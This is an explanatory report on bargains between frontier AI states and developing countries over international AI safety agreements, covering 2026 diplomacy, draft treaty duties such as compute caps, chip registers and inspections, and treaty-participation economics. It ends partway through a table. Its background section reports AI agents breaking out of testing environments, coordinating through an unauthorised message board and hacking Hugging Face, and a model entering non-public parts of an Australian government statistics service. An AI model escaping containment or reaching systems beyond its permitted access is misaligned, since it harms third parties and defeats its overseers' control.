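# North-South Bargains for International AI Safety Agreements

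## Background: the countries, the technology and the talks so far

An AI safety agreement is an international agreement that limits, tests or monitors the development or use of artificial intelligence to reduce severe risks that cross borders. As of December 2026, no worldwide treaty of this kind exists. Governments have a United Nations forum and scientific panel, a few declarations, and an arrangement between the United States and China to warn each other about accidents. Most states build none of the systems that such an agreement would mainly cover, but a worldwide agreement would still need their consent and, in some areas, their work. Diplomats faced the same difficulty in negotiations over patents, the ozone layer, the climate and nuclear technology, and each time poorer countries wanted to know what they would get for signing.

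### North and South

Frontier AI states are the countries that host companies developing the most capable general-purpose AI models, chiefly the United States and China. Developing countries, or the Global South, are the low- and middle-income countries, most of them in Africa, Asia and Latin America. Britain, Canada, Germany and similar rich countries belong to neither group. They have their own regulators and laboratories but depend on the United States and China for much of their AI.

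The labels "North" and "South" are rough, and China is the clearest example. It is a frontier AI state, yet in UN negotiations it habitually sides with the Group of 77, the developing countries' caucus. One of its grievances is American limits on chip sales. In *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025) treat export controls as zero-sum thinking that leaves countries less able and less willing to cooperate on safety. The Gulf monarchies are rich but count as part of the South by diplomatic habit. They have capital and cheap energy, and they want a secure supply of advanced chips for their data centres. India has a large software industry and a home market big enough to support its own models, so a ceiling on development could harm it more than it would harm most countries.

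The least developed countries, the UN's category for the poorest states, have more basic needs, such as internet access and reliable electricity. Doreen Bogdan-Martin, head of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, says 2.2 billion people worldwide are still offline (ITU, *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI*, 2026). A right to buy advanced chips is of little use to a country without reliable electricity, so an offer that persuades the United Arab Emirates may not interest Malawi.

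These countries all depend on others for AI. The United States and China hold most of the world's advanced chips, computing infrastructure and AI capability, according to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026). Compute, the specialised chips and data centres needed to train and run AI models, is the scarcest of these. Everyone else chooses between proprietary American systems, which stay on the company's servers, and Chinese open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with enough hardware can run and alter them. Either way, the country using the model did not build it and does not fully control it. In late November, when the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wanted to know how fast the most advanced AI was progressing, he rang the heads of two American or American-owned companies, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and arranged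 to speak to the head of a third, OpenAI.

The gap in chips is wide even between the two leaders, the United States and China. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in November that the H200, a second-tier chip from the American company Nvidia, was still the most advanced China could buy under licence, and that China's own chip industry was "probably many years behind". Bessent was defending American policy, so this is an advocate's estimate. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in the same week the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions again and extended them to overseas data centres where Chinese firms rent computing power. Because those data centres are in other countries, Washington already partly decides what third countries may do with the hardware they host.

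Interest in AI diplomacy has spread to many more countries than AI hardware has. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (NYU Center on International Cooperation, 2026) counts 128 of 194 speakers who raised AI at the UN General Assembly in September 2026, against five delegations four years earlier. The number of countries that can take part in talks depends on the forum, and developing countries are best represented in the forums that do the least binding work. All 193 UN members may take part in the UN's Global Dialogue on AI. The Group of 20 (G20), where Britain hopes to negotiate a compact, has 19 member countries plus the European Union and the African Union. Twenty countries, about one UN member in ten, signed the main declaration of the autumn at its launch. The US-China arrangement has two parties.

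### Why the risks cross borders

The talks focus mainly on two kinds of severe risk, misuse and loss of control. On misuse, France argued before the UN Security Council that AI makes it easier to obtain cyber, biological and chemical expertise that has both peaceful and harmful uses. A person who could not design a pathogen or break into a power grid alone might be able to do so with a capable model. Loss of control means that a system acts in ways its developers did not intend and cannot readily stop. Burnham is particularly worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors with little or no human direction.

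Both kinds of harm can cross borders. A pathogen spreads wherever people go, regardless of where it was made. Software can reach any machine on the same network, and a copied model can run wherever someone has the hardware for it. But the state that suffers the harm usually has no authority over the company that trained the model.

Two incidents in 2026 showed that AI tests can affect systems outside the developer's control. In July, a swarm of autonomous agents built by OpenAI broke out of their testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The UN's scientific panel described the episode in September, according to the NYU Center on International Cooperation. In June, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of a statistics service belonging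 to Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached any individual patient's records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The known damage was slight, but a private test in one country had reached a government system in another without anyone intending an attack.

Broader statistics support an international agreement less strongly than they seem to. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh cite a rise in documented AI incidents from about 400 in 2019 to over 7,900 in 2024. Those figures come from a monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. They mix incidents of every size, and some of the growth must come from wider use of AI and heavier press coverage. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh also cite the EU's cybersecurity agency, which recorded 11,079 attacks of all kinds in the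 year to June 2024. Only 322, under 3 per cent, hit more than one EU member state. If AI incidents follow the same pattern, most will stay inside one country and national law can deal with them. The case for an international agreement depends on how severe the rare cross-border incidents could be.

### Where the talks stand in December 2026

The UN track is the broadest. In 2025 the General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in a single resolution. The panel's 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates and serve in a personal capacity. Its co-chairs are the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. The panel's preliminary report, published a week before the first Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026, warned that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities.

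In the more than 1,500 written submissions made before the Geneva meeting, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Capacity-building means help with the skills, institutions and infrastructure a country needs to use a technology or carry out a treaty duty. Most other groups, which included companies, academics and civil society, put safety first. ITU's tally combines rich and poor governments, so it does not show how far developing countries drove the result. It does suggest that an agreement offering only safety would address many governments' second priority rather than their first.

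A proposal for a "Dialogue of Dialogues" came out of Geneva. It would link existing initiatives through shared terminology, comparable risk categories and compatible incident reports. Chatham House judges this useful for countries outside the US-China rivalry, but says plainly that it cannot impose binding limits on either power. The dialogue would also exist alongside two rival groupings, the American-led Pax Silica and China's World AI Cooperation Organization.

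Three developments occurred within a week in September. On the 21st, the leaders of Finland and Norway published a joint statement with other governments, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The signatories want companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to do their work. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also urge UN members to explore a new international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross predefined capability thresholds.

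The signatories come from several regions. They include Australia, Canada, Germany, Spain, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan, Moldova, Türkiye, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, as well as the president of the European Commission. Neither frontier AI state had signed at launch. India had not signed either, nor had any country in Latin America or any of the least developed countries. The text has two passages plainly meant for countries like these: oversight should not widen the gap in access to AI's benefits, and countries in all regions should have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation. Neither passage comes with money or a deadline. The statement remains open for others to endorse.

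Two days later France, as president of the Security Council, convened the Council's first meeting devoted to safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. The United States and China took opposite positions. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

The United States reached its own deal with China the same week. Sedensky (2026), in *Bessent*, reported for the Associated Press that Bessent had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents affecting national security in talks with the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng. The proposal excluded chip export controls, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. By 26 September, after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, both governments had confirmed the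 result. ChinaTechNews.com Staff (2026), in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, presented the two official wordings, which match closely. The two governments will hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI (which the White House, following President Donald Trump's preference, calls "super intelligence"), with a further round due in November, and will have a bilateral channel for incidents.

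The two governments have made little else public. As of mid-November, they had not said who would staff the channel, what counts as a reportable incident, or what either side should do after an alert. Christopher LaRoche warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one government could mistake a technical failure for an attack. The published terms do not require either government to pass a warning on to a third country, even one whose systems are affected.

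Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should be launched without human involvement. According to the Chinese foreign ministry, Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control, but the ministry described no specific safety mechanism that the two leaders had agreed on (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The evidence for the military pledge is therefore, for now, mainly Bessent's statement. The two presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

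At Shenzhen, Trump also restated the American position in its broadest form. According to pool reports relayed in IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), he opposed "any form of robust regulation" that would control or stifle the technology and said the United States would not allow it. EconoTimes reports that he opposed global regulation. The first version would also rule out strict domestic law, but under either one a worldwide regulator is unacceptable. Trump said he resists a slowdown because it would help China catch up.

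The United States is still willing to talk. The Trump administration proposed the incident channel, and Bessent expected to raise pre-release checks on advanced systems with Beijing. American officials object to universal institutions but seem comfortable with arrangements between the two leading powers. This is awkward for developing countries, because the state with the most to offer them prefers to negotiate without them.

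Smaller coalitions have kept going regardless. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that governments, researchers and leading AI companies pledged in Paris on 9 November to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents. On 30 November Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", to be agreed during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four guardrails: people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts must be able to check developers' work; and the public must be able to trust that AI serves ends such as science and medicine and is kept from bad actors. None of the guardrails covers who gets access to the technology or who pays. Burnham also offered other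 countries the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute, which is to publish draft international standards before the Miami summit.

### What counts as a bargain

In a bargain between frontier AI states and developing countries, states accept duties in return for benefits, exemptions or a say. A duty might be to report incidents or control what happens in a data centre. Benefits include money, equipment, skills and access to models. An exemption releases a country from part of the general rule or gives it longer to comply. A say means a vote, or at least a seat, in the bodies that write and revise the rules.

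The definition excludes much current practice. American chip restrictions are not a bargain, because the affected countries have not agreed to them. A gift of computers with no obligations attached is not a bargain either. The Finnish-Norwegian Call comes closer because it covers testing, incident reporting and wider access to expertise, but no signatory has yet made any of these conditional on another.

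## What an agreement would ask of countries that do not build frontier AI

Governments have so far published principles on AI safety, while researchers have written the detailed lists of duties. The strictest is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that expects superintelligent AI to wipe out humanity if companies build it with today's methods. The treaty would halt progress towards such systems worldwide, perhaps for decades, under a council initially made up of the United States and China. Miotti (2023) drafted a shorter, similar treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose reserving all advanced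 AI development for one international institution.

Two other proposals are milder. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) would let companies keep building large models unless auditors found the risks unacceptable. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) would have a new International AI Organization certify each country's regulation of AI, and members would refuse certain trade with countries that failed certification. No government has adopted any of the five proposals, and Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for theirs does not yet exist.

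### Limits on training

Most of these proposals start from a threshold for the computation used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs. Miotti, Hausenloy and colleagues, and Scher and colleagues all suggest banning training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. This is a low limit. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model near the state of the art in 2025, took about three times as much, and the EU's AI Act applies its "systemic risk" rules only above 10²⁵.

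A ministry would have to pass a law, name an authority to enforce it and check whether anyone was breaking it. Even in a country with no frontier developers, a ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP could affect some projects. Figures from Scher and colleagues imply that a cluster of 1,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, would reach that ceiling in about 12 days. They put the price of 16 such chips at about $500,000 in 2025, so 1,000 would cost about $31 million. Few universities could afford that, but a large telecoms company or the government of Brazil or Indonesia could. The ban might therefore stop an ambitious national model long before the country came near the frontier, though in Malawi it would probably stop nobody.

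Scher and colleagues propose that smaller projects should also need permission, with monitoring of any training run above 10²² FLOP, which is about a week's work for 16 H100s. The developer would have to show the organisation all the code and data, use only approved methods, and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. A university in Nairobi or Chennai that wanted to train a medium-sized language model would therefore need the consent of two foreign governments. The direct expense would be modest, but the country would give up a significant degree of sovereignty. The organisation could make exceptions for uses it thought safe, such as medical technology.

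The lost opportunity could also last a long time. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP. Under the same draft, their owners could keep running them, with a limit on retraining, but a latecomer could not build an equivalent. Developing countries say they will not accept rules that lock in their disadvantage, as this one would.

The ceiling might also fall. Better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given level of capability about threefold each year. To hold capability constant, the ceiling would have to drop at the same rate, to about 1/243 of its original level after five years. Scher and colleagues hope to avoid most of this reduction by also restricting research.

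### Data centres and chips

The proposals differ widely on data centres. Miotti would have governments declare the size and location of large concentrations of advanced chips, and later negotiate access for outside investigators. Hausenloy and colleagues would have each government order cloud-computing companies to block oversized training runs. They see no need for new domestic monitoring, because the companies already track what their customers use. But where the provider is Amazon or Microsoft, a developing country's ministry would be giving orders to a much larger foreign company and relying on that company's own usage figures.

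The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues goes much further. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to sit in a declared building that inspectors could enter. Each government would have 120 days to find every such cluster and register its location, type, quantity and serial numbers, with updates at least every 90 days. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a monitored site and use them remotely. A ministry would need a reporting law, sales records from importers and staff who can identify the hardware in a server room. The 120-day deadline looks unrealistic, since the draft's own appendix allows two years for registering clusters of 16 to 100 chips, the sizes a university or start-up might own.

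Chip tracking would continue after registration. Nobody could transfer AI chips, even within one country, without 14 days' notice and the organisation's approval. The organisation would normally approve sales between members and reject sales to non-members. Any transfer of chip-making equipment would need the agreement of both the United States and China, so India's hopes of a domestic chip industry would depend on those two governments.

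Inspectors would have continuous access to declared sites. They might also use tamper-proof cameras, power measurements and a mechanism that lets the council switch chips off remotely when it cannot verify compliance. A country would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours and could face up to 20 such inspections a year. The council's members would pay for the organisation's regular budget, so a poor country would pay mainly for its own registers and inspectors.

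Giving up control over the hardware is the more serious concession. A government that withdrew would have to give a year's notice and, during that year, hand over its registered clusters or disable them permanently. India and the Gulf monarchies would bear most of this burden. A country with hardly any chips would mainly have to show that it had nothing it needed to declare.

### Open-weight models and research

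Limits on open-weight models would affect many more countries than limits on training, because far more people can run a published model than can build one. Miotti would oblige governments to prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of systems above the ceiling. Read literally, that covers a hospital running DeepSeek-V3 on its own server. A ministry could not enforce this rule, because anyone may have kept a copy of the model. Scher and colleagues also think it is infeasible to stop people from using models whose weights are already public, and would ban only large modifications to them.

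Both texts would still end new open-weight releases above the ceiling. For many developing countries, an open-weight model is the only capable system they can run without a foreign company's continuing permission. They could keep existing models, at least under the 2025 draft, but these would become less useful over time. The case for the ban is that a published model is very hard to contain. Trager and colleagues point out that running a model takes far less computation than training it, so controls work best before and during training.

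The restrictions on research would mostly affect countries with many engineers, India most of all. Scher and colleagues propose restricting work on more efficient training of general-purpose systems, on training across scattered computers, and on better AI chips. Members could not fund, host, teach or publish prohibited research. Each government would need an agency that kept in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and could punish violations. American and Chinese officials might also interview the researchers. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted.

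### Incident reports and emergency plans

Incident reporting is probably the least demanding of the duties. Miotti proposes that governments report suspected dangerous development to the UN Security Council, join an international hotline and protect whistleblowers. The draft by Scher and colleagues would require a government to acknowledge another member's query within 36 hours and give an explanation within five days. A small office could do this if it had technically competent staff, who are scarce in many ministries.

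Developing countries would also benefit from a wider reporting duty, because they are more likely to suffer an incident that began abroad than to cause one. Australia suffered such an incident when an OpenAI model entered its health insurance statistics service. A wider duty would entitle other countries to warnings that they are not guaranteed under the US-China channel.

Emergency plans would be harder. Miotti would require each state to test regularly whether it could halt a dangerous training run or stop a dangerous model from spreading. Miotti's examples include cutting off access to a model that people use over the internet. A government can order this, but if the model runs on servers abroad, the government needs help from the company or the host country to carry out the order.

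### Audits and trade with uncertified countries

Scholefield and colleagues propose that an international network of AI safety institutes audit models, information security and company governance, and decide whether to pause a project. In early 2025 they listed such institutes, or similar bodies, in Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. Most developing countries would therefore have to set one up or trust other countries' auditors. The auditors' tools are also immature. Britain's institute has said that its evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe.

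Trager and colleagues propose certifying countries rather than companies or models, borrowing from the regimes for civil aviation, shipping and money laundering. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified countries. They could also stop selling specialised chips to uncertified countries. After some lead time, a country might have to write these bans into law to keep its certificate. This would reduce the temptation to leave enforcement to others, because a country that failed to enforce the bans would lose access to certified countries' markets.

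They argue that developing countries could join at low cost, especially if the new organisation monitored companies on their behalf. This is plausible for the monitoring, but a ministry would still have to persuade the organisation that its regulator was competent. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) suggests what a demanding assessor might look for. Its criteria for cross-border enforcement include a mechanism for handling disputes, joint investigations or similar cooperation since 2024, rulings on foreign AI providers, and reviews of cross-border services. A regulator with a handful of specialists would struggle to show all of these.

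The trade ban could cost much more than the monitoring. Customs officers cannot tell by looking at a product which model went into it, and Trager and colleagues concede that regulators may find AI supply chains nearly inscrutable unless they can rely on one another's standards. The cost also depends on who joins first, since they suggest that a small group could start the system and expand it later. If that group included the United States but not China, a developing country that joined would have to refuse Chinese AI products, and perhaps other goods that contain them. A country whose companies had built their services on Chinese open-weight models would face large costs. Staying out might cost it at least as much if its main export markets had joined.

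### Whose participation matters

A country can matter to an AI agreement without building frontier models. *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023) criticises other researchers for assuming that only the United States, China and Europe would count, and gives four reasons for thinking otherwise. Some countries in the South could host the computers that train highly capable models. Some supply the workers who rate models' answers, a step in training known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers in these countries could adapt open-weight models in dangerous ways. Finally, developing countries have often shaped international rules, including those on climate and patents.

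Their evidence on hosting came mainly from India and Singapore, with some from Brazil, South Africa and other South-East Asian countries. India had built 18 supercomputers under a national programme, and Amazon and Microsoft had each announced plans for more than a gigawatt of data centres there over ten years. The researchers took 10 megawatts as the minimum for training the most capable models of the time, and only 325 to 1,400 data centres worldwide had reached that size. The main objection was that companies had so far trained their largest models close to home. Abungu and colleagues replied that training, unlike answering users' questions, does not need constant contact with customers, so a company could do it far away if land or electricity were cheaper there.

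Some of the four arguments look stronger than they did in 2023, and others look weaker. Abungu and colleagues thought it unlikely that countries such as India would lose access to the best chips. American export controls have since covered dozens of countries and now apply to some data centres abroad. A host government therefore has less freedom than Abungu and colleagues assumed, though the wider controls also suggest that American officials take the relocation of computing seriously. The argument about human raters looks weaker because developers now train more with rewards that a computer can check, such as whether a program passes its tests. The argument about open-weight models looks stronger because published models now come close to the frontier.

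Countries that re-export chips matter because an export ban fails if buyers elsewhere ship the chips on. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China by late 2025. Even 100,000 is enough for a very large data centre. Any regime that tracks chips would need honest customs officers in the ports and free-trade zones that smuggled chips pass through.

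Suppliers of minerals have a weaker claim. Under the 2025 draft, monitoring of chip production starts at the factory, and the real bottlenecks are at that stage or just before it. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all of the most advanced lithography machines. A mining country could raise costs, but inspectors would learn little about AI from its mines. Energy is different, because countries with cheap electricity are likely to host data centres. A data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips uses as much power as a small city.

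Potential havens are harder to list, since a haven needs only a permissive government, some electricity and a supply of chips. A cluster of 1,000 H100s could break the 10²⁴ ceiling in 12 days and would draw about 0.7 megawatts before cooling. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a site with 10,000 chips. They are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect that finding one with fewer than 100 would be quite difficult. To find sites that small, outsiders depend on the local police, tax office and electricity company.

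The remaining countries can influence an agreement through their votes and public positions. Abungu and colleagues worried that governments in the South might oppose limits on highly capable AI in every forum if they came to see it as essential to their development. Their support for limits can also help. Kenya and South Africa signed the Finnish-Norwegian call in September, which made it harder to dismiss as a project of rich countries.

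### Would a deal between the United States and China be enough?

The simplest objection is that an agreement between the United States and China, which have most of the developers and chips, would be enough. It would be quicker to negotiate and would spare other countries the registers and inspections. Those countries are also a long way behind. A count of significant machine-learning systems from 2022, which Trager and colleagues reproduce, gives the United States 16, Britain eight and China three. India and Singapore had one each, and no other country in the South appeared among the ten listed. If the United States and China stopped building frontier AI, the next developer to worry about would more likely be in Britain or France than in the South.

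Scher and colleagues reply that the effect would wear off. They estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, but the pause was not enforced elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Companies could also move. Trager and colleagues warn of a race to the bottom in which governments offer lax rules to attract AI firms, and Abungu and colleagues add that poorer governments have stronger reasons to offer such terms because they need the investment more.

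An agreement would need cooperation from more countries over time, because reaching a given capability takes less computation each year. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 100,000 H100s about 12 days. Those chips would cost roughly $3 billion, and the site would be hard to hide from satellites, so an agreement that covers only the largest runs could begin with the two powers and a few host countries. If the computation needed for the same capability keeps falling threefold a year, it will drop to 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over four years, and 1,000 chips would be enough. After ten years, a single H100 could complete the training in about three weeks. Keeping the capability out of reach for that long would take cooperation from almost every country, and Scher and colleagues are unsure whether anyone could monitor computing at that scale. The threefold rate is an average of past progress and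 could rise or fall.

Other countries may not have to agree to the restrictions, only comply with them. Scher and colleagues believe that a determined coalition led by the United States and China could bring in most states with security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure, and put pressure on the rest. Their draft agreement allows for sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes on facilities, including those of states that never signed. Coercion might work against one large data centre, but it is a poor way to find 1,000 chips in a warehouse. For that, the coalition would need willing local officials and people prepared to inform on their employers.

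Hausenloy and colleagues argue that legitimacy requires opening membership to every country, both to spread the benefits fairly and to make the ban effective. But they also see a conflict with security, so they propose that many countries join the ban while only a few take part in the most advanced research. Most developing countries would then have to accept the full prohibition and wait for the institution to share its results.

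Miotti's wording has a similar imbalance. States would undertake to prohibit systems above the ceiling, but only to "collaborate in good-faith" on sharing the benefits. A finance minister could estimate the cost of the first promise fairly closely but could not put a figure on the second.

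## Why a country joins a treaty or stays out

No authority can make a state sign a treaty or keep it from leaving. A government therefore needs a reason to join a treaty that requires it to give up an ambitious national AI model or open its data centres to foreign inspectors. Economists call an agreement self-enforcing when no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. The theory grew out of work on environmental treaties, which also provide most of the statistical evidence on it.

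### Free-riding

Free-riding means benefiting from other people's efforts without contributing. All countries can gain by cooperating to protect the climate or the ozone layer, but each gains even more if the others do the work. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, the economist Scott Barrett (1994) used two mathematical models to study how far treaties can overcome this temptation. One model determines the number of members, the treaty's terms and the behaviour of non-members together. In the other, countries face the same choice repeatedly and indefinitely, and a punishment works only if the countries imposing it have no reason to call it off. In both models, when many countries share a resource, a treaty achieves little more than they would have achieved without one.

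In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) argue that governments and companies may spend too little on safety and rely on others, because nobody can exclude a country from the benefits of a safer world. They also describe an exception, a "privileged group" of states that gain so much from a public good that they will provide it whatever others do. The United States and China might restrain their own companies for this reason, although neither can secure a data centre in a third country by doing so.

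Unlike safety, chips and access to models are things their owners can withhold. An agreement that offers them only to members gives countries a reason to join that safety alone does not.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented figures, that complying with an AI safety agreement would cost a developing country 5 and bring it a benefit of 1. It would lose 4 by joining, so it stays out. Its compliance would also be worth 3 to each of two frontier AI states. The total benefit of 7 exceeds the cost of 5, so all three could gain if the frontier states paid the developing country part of their benefit.

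That money is a side payment, a benefit that makes a country better off joining than staying out. A payment of 4 covers the shortfall, and anything more gives the country a reason to sign. The two frontier AI states each gain 3 from the country's compliance, so neither will pay 4 alone. If they split the bill equally, each pays 2 and ends up 1 ahead. The country may hold out for more, up to almost the 6 they gain together. If one of the frontier AI states valued the country's compliance at 5, it would be a privileged group of one and would pay the whole 4 itself.

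Now suppose that members impose a trade penalty on non-members, which would cost the country 2. The country now loses 2 by staying out and 4 by joining, so a payment of 2 is enough, half of what was needed without the penalty. Either frontier AI state could now afford the payment alone, which gives each a new reason to wait for the other to pay.

With this change, the developing country joins but ends up 2 worse off than if nobody had proposed a treaty. The penalty leaves the burden of compliance unchanged and shifts half the shortfall onto the poorest of the three countries. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argued that a climate treaty must enforce both participation and compliance, but warned that powerful trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy. In this example, the threat may not be credible because a penalty usually hurts the countries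 that impose it too, so they may prefer not to carry it out once the developing country has refused. The terms may also lack legitimacy, since a government that joins only to avoid a loss is unlikely to consider them fair.

A rival power can raise the payment needed to get a country to join by improving its outside option, which is what the country can get by not joining. If a rival offers 2 for staying out, the frontier AI states must pay 6: 4 for the shortfall and 2 to match the rival. They gain only 6 from the country's compliance, so a rival offer half the size of the original payment of 4 leaves them with no surplus.

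| Situation (invented figures) | Payment needed | Surplus left for the two frontier AI states |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty and no rival | 4 | 2 |
| Trade penalty of 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Rival's offer of 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Penalty and rival's offer together | 4 | 2 |

The table assumes that threatening a penalty costs nothing and that everyone knows the figures. In real negotiations, a developing country has reason to overstate its costs, and the states that would pay have reason to understate their gains.

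### Minimum-participation clauses

A state binds itself to a treaty by ratifying it, usually after a vote in parliament. Under a minimum-participation clause, the treaty takes effect only when a set number of countries have ratified it. Such a clause would help the two frontier AI states share the cost, since neither would owe anything until both had ratified the treaty.

A minimum participation requirement can also discourage free-riding. In an invented example with ten countries, each country's compliance costs it 5 and is worth 1 to every one of the ten, itself included. If all comply, each receives 10 at a cost of 5, a net gain of 5. A country that drops out while the others comply still receives 9 and bears no cost, so it is tempted to leave. If the treaty lapses unless all ten take part, a country that leaves gains 0 instead of 5, so it does better to stay.

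However, the other nine might not let the treaty lapse, because each would still be 4 ahead if they carried on. A country that expects them to continue can safely stay out. The threat becomes believable only when membership is down to six, because if one of the six leaves, the other five only break even and have no reason to continue. So six countries join and four free-ride.

With these figures, the treaty has six members however many countries there are. Those six secure 60 per cent of the net gain from full cooperation if there are ten countries, but about 3 per cent if there are 190. This pattern is why Barrett is pessimistic about problems that many countries share.

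Actual membership is often much larger. Koubi, Mohrenberg and Bernauer (2020), in *Ratification of Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, count 197 parties to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer and 192 to the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. But Kyoto set emission targets only for a listed group of countries, so most of its members gave up little by ratifying. McLean and Stone found that the European Union also offered most Kyoto participants selective incentives outside the treaty, such as EU membership. The Montreal Protocol included a fund for developing countries and a ban on trade with non-members.

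Newer models also give more hopeful results. *The Participation Dilemma*, a survey by Bellelli, Aftab and Scarpa, reports that economists have shown side payments, trade restrictions and minimum-participation rules can each enlarge membership under the right conditions. Models in which countries may join at different times give better results than models in which they make a single, final choice. Some evidence from actual treaties also supports minimum-participation rules. Leinaweaver's 2012 study of 55 environmental agreements, which the survey describes, found that those with a participation threshold tended to attract more ratifications.

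### Demanding duties or wide membership

Many scholars think a treaty can seldom be both demanding and widely accepted. In the worked example, a stricter duty would raise the country's cost above 5 but might not raise its own benefit above 1. Governments also have reasons to avoid precise duties, which leave them less room to adapt when circumstances change, make breaches easier for other countries to spot, and let everyone calculate in advance who will bear the highest costs.

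The Mediterranean Plan, an agreement on marine pollution, is a standard example of the trade-off between how many countries join a treaty and how strict its rules are. Downs and colleagues wrote in 1996 that governments reached consensus on the plan by removing all meaningful restrictions on dumping and leaving out enforcement. Pollution then increased. Gilligan replied in 2004 with a model in which the trade-off appears only if all members must adopt the same policy. If their duties can differ, a treaty can admit a reluctant country without relaxing the rules for the others.

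Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, tested the claim on 211 global environmental treaties and protocols. They recorded which features each text contained and counted its ratifications up to 2006, which ranged from 1 to 180. They used negative binomial regression, which suits counts that vary widely, and controlled for how many years each treaty had been open.

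Treaties with precise numerical targets had 30 per cent fewer ratifications than otherwise similar treaties, while those with provisions for settling disputes had 29 per cent more. Monitoring and enforcement provisions made no detectable difference. Bernauer and colleagues concluded that negotiators need not always weaken a treaty to win members, but they acknowledge that the monitoring and enforcement in these treaties may be too weak to deter countries from joining. The finding may therefore not hold for continuous inspection or the remote switching-off of chips, both of which Scher and colleagues propose for AI.

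Two members of the same team, Spilker and Koubi, later got a less encouraging result in *The effects of treaty legality and domestic institutional hurdles* (2016). They followed about 160 countries and 220 treaties year by year from 1950 to 2000, and used logistic regression to estimate the odds that a country would ratify a treaty in a given year if it had not already done so. They classed a treaty as "hard" if it had at least two of three features: numerical targets, monitoring or enforcement, and a procedure for disputes. Hard treaties had 24 per cent lower odds of ratification.

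The two results are hard to reconcile, because dispute procedures seemed to attract countries in the first study but count towards hardness in the second. Leinaweaver's study adds to the difficulty by linking precise targets to more ratifications. Demanding duties probably deter some countries, but the average effect looks moderate.

Which countries stay out may matter more than the average. von Stein (2008), in *The International Law and Politics of Climate Change*, studied ratification of the main climate agreements and found that harder commitments can deter the states whose practices are furthest from what the treaty requires. For an AI agreement, those would be the countries with large chip clusters and ambitious AI plans, whose membership would matter most.

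### Money and flexibility

Financial and technical assistance has a clearer effect than strictness does. The table compares the two larger studies. In its right-hand column, the figures for assistance and global problems are published coefficients converted into changes in odds.

| Treaty feature | Change in number of ratifications (Bernauer and colleagues) | Change in yearly odds of ratifying (Spilker and Koubi) |
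|---|---|---|
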